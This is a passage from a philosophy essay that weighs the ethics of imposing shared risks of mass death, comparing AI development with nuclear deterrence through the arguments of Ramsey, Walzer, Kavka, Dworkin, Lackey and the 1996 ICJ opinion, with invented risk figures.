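Projects can also give people a reason to want AI. A cancer researcher who would hate to see her work end with humanity may think that AI offers the best chance of finishing it. She would then have a complaint against stopping AI development as well as against risking extinction.

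The multiplier of 2.5 for Sam is therefore a generous estimate of the difference between a shared risk and a private one. The difference should be smaller when the comparison is with traffic, where the children are already at risk. A multiplier of 2.5 could still decide a close case. AI worth $20 to each person would justify a one-in-a-million private risk of death, since avoiding that risk is worth only $10. Avoiding the same risk of extinction would be worth $25 to Sam, so $20 would not be enough. A release that added one in 20,000 to the risk of extinction would cost him $1,250 instead of $500, but the company could probably still find someone who would lose more than that from a delay. For Sam's complaint about a one-in-a-million extinction risk to be as strong as Leila's complaint about her 2% risk, he would have to lose 20,000 times as much as she would.

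## Nuclear deterrence as an earlier case of risk imposed on everyone

The fear of dying along with one's children and one's whole country is older than AI. Under nuclear deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of civilians in the attacking country. In the 1980s, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could also cause a nuclear winter, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests around the world. No government asked foreigners to consent to this risk. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so its risk is not fully correlated, but it is much closer to fully correlated than the risk from traffic.

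A utilitarian could judge nuclear deterrence by estimating how many deaths it prevents or causes. Many philosophers thought such estimates leave something out, because deterrence involves a threat to kill innocent people. Others were more troubled by the risk it imposes on everyone. Objections to the risk also apply to AI, but objections to the threat mostly don't, because AI companies are not threatening anyone.

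### The babies on the bumpers

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a Labor Day weekend on which nobody dies on American roads because every driver has found a baby tied to the front bumper and is driving with extraordinary care. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives as a mere means of restraining drivers. Nuclear deterrence similarly uses civilians' lives to restrain their leaders.

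Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, replied that the analogy misses why deterrence is so easy to live with. The babies are tied up and would probably be traumatised, whereas deterrence doesn't injure or confine the civilians it threatens, who go to work, raise families and hardly think about it. Walzer still considered the threat immoral. He compared it to preventing murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, which would be repugnant even if the police never had to carry it out. He tolerated deterrence only because states had no other practical defence against a nuclear-armed enemy, and he thought they had a duty to look for a way out.

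If the babies really prevented every accident, they would run no risk, and an ex ante contractualist would grant them only a small complaint about fright and discomfort. People who still find the scheme outrageous must be objecting to something other than risk. Walzer's reply that deterrence is easy to live with, by contrast, leaves out risk. People who never notice a danger are just as likely to die from it, so their complaint is no weaker.

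Steven Lee, who examined the puzzles of nuclear threats in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (1985), also compared deterrence with hostage-taking. A kidnapper who threatens a child to control her parents wrongs the child, even if the parents pay and she comes home unhurt. Someone who hid a remote-controlled bomb in the child's house would also be using her as a hostage, even if she could come and go. Civilians under nuclear threat can likewise be hostages even though, as Walzer rightly says, they can move about freely.

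### Intending to kill and putting people at risk

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Suppose a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and spies would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people when there was almost nothing left to defend. But a nation that sincerely intends to retaliate will probably never have to. Most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one also matters because it helps deter the attack that would prompt retaliation. Kavka thinks it is right to form the intention if it is very likely to prevent a terrible injustice and the expected benefits greatly exceed the costs.

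The philosopher James Sterba objected that an armed robber who sincerely threatens to shoot also hopes that he won't have to. Kavka answered that the robber's threat doesn't prevent any injustice. If the victim had stolen the gunman's money, and the gunman needed it back for an operation to save his child's life, it would be less clear that the threat was wrong.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, allow no such exceptions. They argue that the Western nuclear powers are not bluffing and have a permanent intention to kill large numbers of innocent people in certain circumstances. According to Peace Magazine's *The Crime of Deterrence*, they conclude that unilateral disarmament is a moral duty. They also held that the West had a duty to oppose the Soviet Union. But Grisez had argued in a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, that no bad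 consequence of dismantling the deterrent could justify keeping it.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) had already criticised this type of argument, although he too opposed deterrence. If the ban on intending to kill innocent people is absolute, a state that deters attack without ever firing a missile acts just as wrongly as one that destroys cities, which McMahan finds absurd. If the ban is not absolute, good enough consequences could override it.

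He also imagines two small countries that face a nuclear-armed enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if the enemy attacks. Incertia's leaders have scruples and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia, so Incertia's leaders are more likely than Sinceria's to use nuclear weapons. Yet only Sinceria does wrong according to an argument based on intention, even though it is the less dangerous of the two.

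McMahan would object to the risk instead. On his view, it is wrong, other things being equal, to support a policy under which one's government might commit mass murder in one's name. This view also explains why a leader could permissibly bluff if he was certain that he would never fire and that nobody else could fire. Since McMahan's objection is not absolute, its force depends partly on the size of the risk.

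Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, separates intention from risk with two imaginary machines, each of which can deflect half of all incoming missiles. An "autoretaliator" sends them to the attacker's cities. A "bounce-back" shield returns them to their launch sites, which may also be near cities. The two machines could endanger the same number of civilians, but Dworkin accepts only the shield. If the enemy moved its launch sites or its people so that the civilians were safe, he argues, the shield's owner would not have to change anything, but the autoretaliator's owner would have to find a new way to threaten the civilians, because that plan works by putting them in danger.

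An AI company passes the same test, because if everyone became immune to harm from its systems, it could still sell them, probably more easily.

| Case | Does the plan need civilians to be in danger? | Are civilians in danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere nuclear threat | Yes | Yes |
| Autoretaliator | Yes | Yes |
| Perfectly safe bluff | No, it only needs the enemy to think so | No |
| Bounce-back shield | No | Yes |
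| Dangerous AI release | No | Yes |

A company that releases a dangerous system is therefore not holding people hostage or intending to kill them, but that does not make the release permissible. Dworkin admits that his view would allow the shield even if it sent missiles into Switzerland. A contractualist who discounts complaints only for improbability would disagree, because a Swiss family would have as strong a complaint against the shield as against a deliberate threat that gave them the same chance of dying.

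### What a bystander can object to

Dworkin also asked whether a nuclear state could justify deterrence to the people it endangers, including those in countries that might suffer a nuclear winter. They cannot count protection from that state's own weapons as a benefit, since disarmament would protect them better. The most promising argument is that fear of nuclear war prevents conventional wars that would be more likely to kill them. Dworkin thought nobody had evidence for this. He added that a government can reasonably claim to endanger people for their own good only if those people can control what it does.

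Kavka replies that Dworkin demands too much. Quarantines can be justified even if they don't benefit the infected people, and car traffic can be justified even if it doesn't benefit people who never drive. He concludes that a practice is justified if its benefits to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others. A contractualist can accept the quarantine example without accepting that conclusion. The quarantine passes a pairwise comparison, the same test that applies to deterrence, because weeks of confinement are a smaller burden than another person's serious risk of death.

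Suppose Anna lives in a nuclear-armed state, and Chanda lives in a distant country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy. The table gives invented figures for each woman's lifetime risk of dying in a war or in a famine caused by one.

| Policy | Anna's risk | Chanda's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear arsenals | 1% | 0.4% |
| Small nuclear arsenals | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| No nuclear weapons | 3% | 0.1% |

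Of the two, only Chanda has a complaint against the large arsenals, which add 0.3 percentage points to her risk and take two points off Anna's. But if the only alternative is to have no nuclear weapons, Anna's complaint against disarming is nearly seven times as strong, and the ex ante contractualist keeps the arsenals. If small arsenals are possible, Chanda has the stronger complaint, because keeping the large arsenals instead adds 0.25 points to her risk, while shrinking them adds only 0.1 to Anna's. Chanda's complaint would also be stronger than Anna's complaint against full disarmament if deterrence did little for Anna, for example if abolishing the weapons raised Anna's risk only to 1.2%.

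In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) calculated that 33% of the world's population lived in nuclear states. Nine states, including India and Pakistan, now have nuclear weapons, and nearly half of the world's population lives in them. A smaller share of people is therefore in Chanda's position than in 1985, but her complaint is no weaker. Some non-nuclear states also have a powerful ally to protect them. Lackey questioned how much allies valued this protection, since Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces.

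Lackey also compares deterrence with driving. He supposes that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, while drivers kill 20,000 people a year inside it. Drivers would take 10,000 years to cause as many deaths, and he doubts that deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe.

An ex ante contractualist would compare each person's risk and get a different answer. On Lackey's figures, an American had about a 1-in-12,000 chance each year of being killed by a driver. The 200 million famine deaths would be about 4% of the people outside the United States, so each of those people would face the same yearly risk from nuclear winter if such a war happened about once in 500 years, rather than once in 10,000. The answers differ because the famine deaths are spread over a population twenty times that of the United States.

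### Gambling when nobody knows the odds

These comparisons need probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for nuclear war. A State Department official who had heard years of talk about calculated risks told Dworkin, "I have never seen a calculation." In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, first published in 1985, Goodin opposes gambling on odds that nobody can know. Disarmament by one side would at least make it certain that the two sides could not destroy each other with nuclear weapons.

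That matters because a one-sided attack would probably be less deadly. Lackey estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as an attack on a disarmed United States. On that estimate, deterrence would have to make war more than fifteen times less likely to save lives on balance. But a disarmed country might also face domination by its enemy. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* describes the choice as between a smaller risk of a greater harm and a greater risk of a smaller harm. Certainty about one outcome doesn't settle that choice, because Anna can reasonably care about the others.

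In 1996, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that threatening or using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this was also true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these points, and the president used a casting vote. The Court also held that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be, which is close to the principle that Kavka rejects. It declined to rule on the policy of deterrence itself. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations.

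The exception the Court left open concerns the survival of the state that uses the weapons. Chanda could point out that a nuclear winter might threaten her country's survival too.

### How AI compares

Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk on someone is fair if they impose a similar risk in return. Two nuclear rivals meet this condition because each threatens the other. Non-nuclear countries cannot impose a similar risk on the nuclear powers, which try to prevent them from ever being able to. With AI, even the citizens of a company's own country cannot impose a similar risk in return.

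Lackey argues that a state cannot claim credit for making everyone safer by not starting a preventive war, just as drivers earn no credit for staying sober. Likewise, an AI company that holds back its most reckless project cannot claim that its restraint makes up for the risk from its other projects.

AI could do more for Chanda than another country's nuclear missiles, which offer her very little. It might, for example, lead to a new medicine that reaches her. If AI did lengthen her life, her complaint against its risk could be weaker than her complaint against an equal risk from nuclear weapons. But she would need good reason to expect this benefit, since a company's hope that its products will eventually reach everyone does not improve her prospects much.

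AI also differs from nuclear deterrence in the alternatives available. Weiner (2023) explains the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that deterrence is a "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side would believe a deliberate threat to start a catastrophe, but both can believe that a crisis might get out of control. Some danger is therefore part of how deterrence works. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, adds that making nuclear war less likely can make conventional war more likely, and that people can condemn mutual destruction as a policy and still be unable to escape the threat of it. AI does not need to be dangerous to cure diseases or write software. A developer can make a system safer without defeating its purpose, although this may take money and time. The risk that remains is therefore harder to excuse than a risk that deterrence needs in order to work.

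### What rivals will do anyway

Defenders of nuclear deterrence, like AI companies, say that a rival would carry on if their own side stopped. Walzer thought this argument had force in the nuclear case. Both sides would be better off if they disarmed together, but each can choose deterrence without the other's agreement, and neither wants to be at the other's mercy.

A nuclear state's weapons may deter its rival from attacking, but a dangerous AI system does not usually prevent a rival's system from going wrong. If two systems each carry an independent 5% risk of killing everyone, building both raises the total risk to nearly 10%. Disarmament by one nuclear power would make a two-sided nuclear war impossible, whereas restraint by one AI developer would not guarantee that the other's system is safe.

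The excuse is better if a careful developer could use its lead to prevent a careless one from acting. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 10% risk of extinction, while the careful developer's carries 6%. If building the safer system were certain to stop the other, everyone's risk would fall by four percentage points. If it had only an even chance of doing so, the total risk would be:

6% + (94% × 50% × 10%) = 10.7%

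People would then be in more danger than if the careful developer had done nothing. With these figures, going ahead makes anyone safer only if the careful developer has at least a 57% chance of stopping its rival.

A government may also fear that a rival would use AI to dominate its citizens, much as earlier governments feared nuclear blackmail. Those citizens have a real complaint against letting their country fall behind, though most people would lose less from foreign domination than from death. Chanda may gain nothing from either country winning, so she can object to both rivals together. States may be unable to disarm alone, but the Court ruled that they must still negotiate disarmament. That ruling resembles the principle that a developer may stay in a race only if it supports a binding limit on everyone.

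### What eighty years without nuclear war prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is good evidence against the highest estimates of the danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would have been under 2%. But with a yearly chance of 1%, it would have been about 45%, and with 0.1%, about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore cannot show that the risk was small enough to impose on Chanda. At 1% a year, someone who lived eighty years would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war.

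These figures assume the risk is the same every year. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects to comparing nuclear war with repeated coin tosses, because earlier events can change later odds. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. People could also learn from a crisis over AI, if they survived it. But the nuclear record is mainly evidence about how governments behave with weapons they control, so we can learn little from it about whether an AI system would stay under control.

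People's long toleration of deterrence shows that many societies will live with a risk of mass death when they think the alternative is worse. Anyone who holds that no benefit could justify such a risk has to condemn deterrence as well as AI, as some philosophers were willing to do. But this toleration does not show that everyone at risk accepted the risk. Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies could at least vote against the policy, while people like Chanda had no vote on it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.
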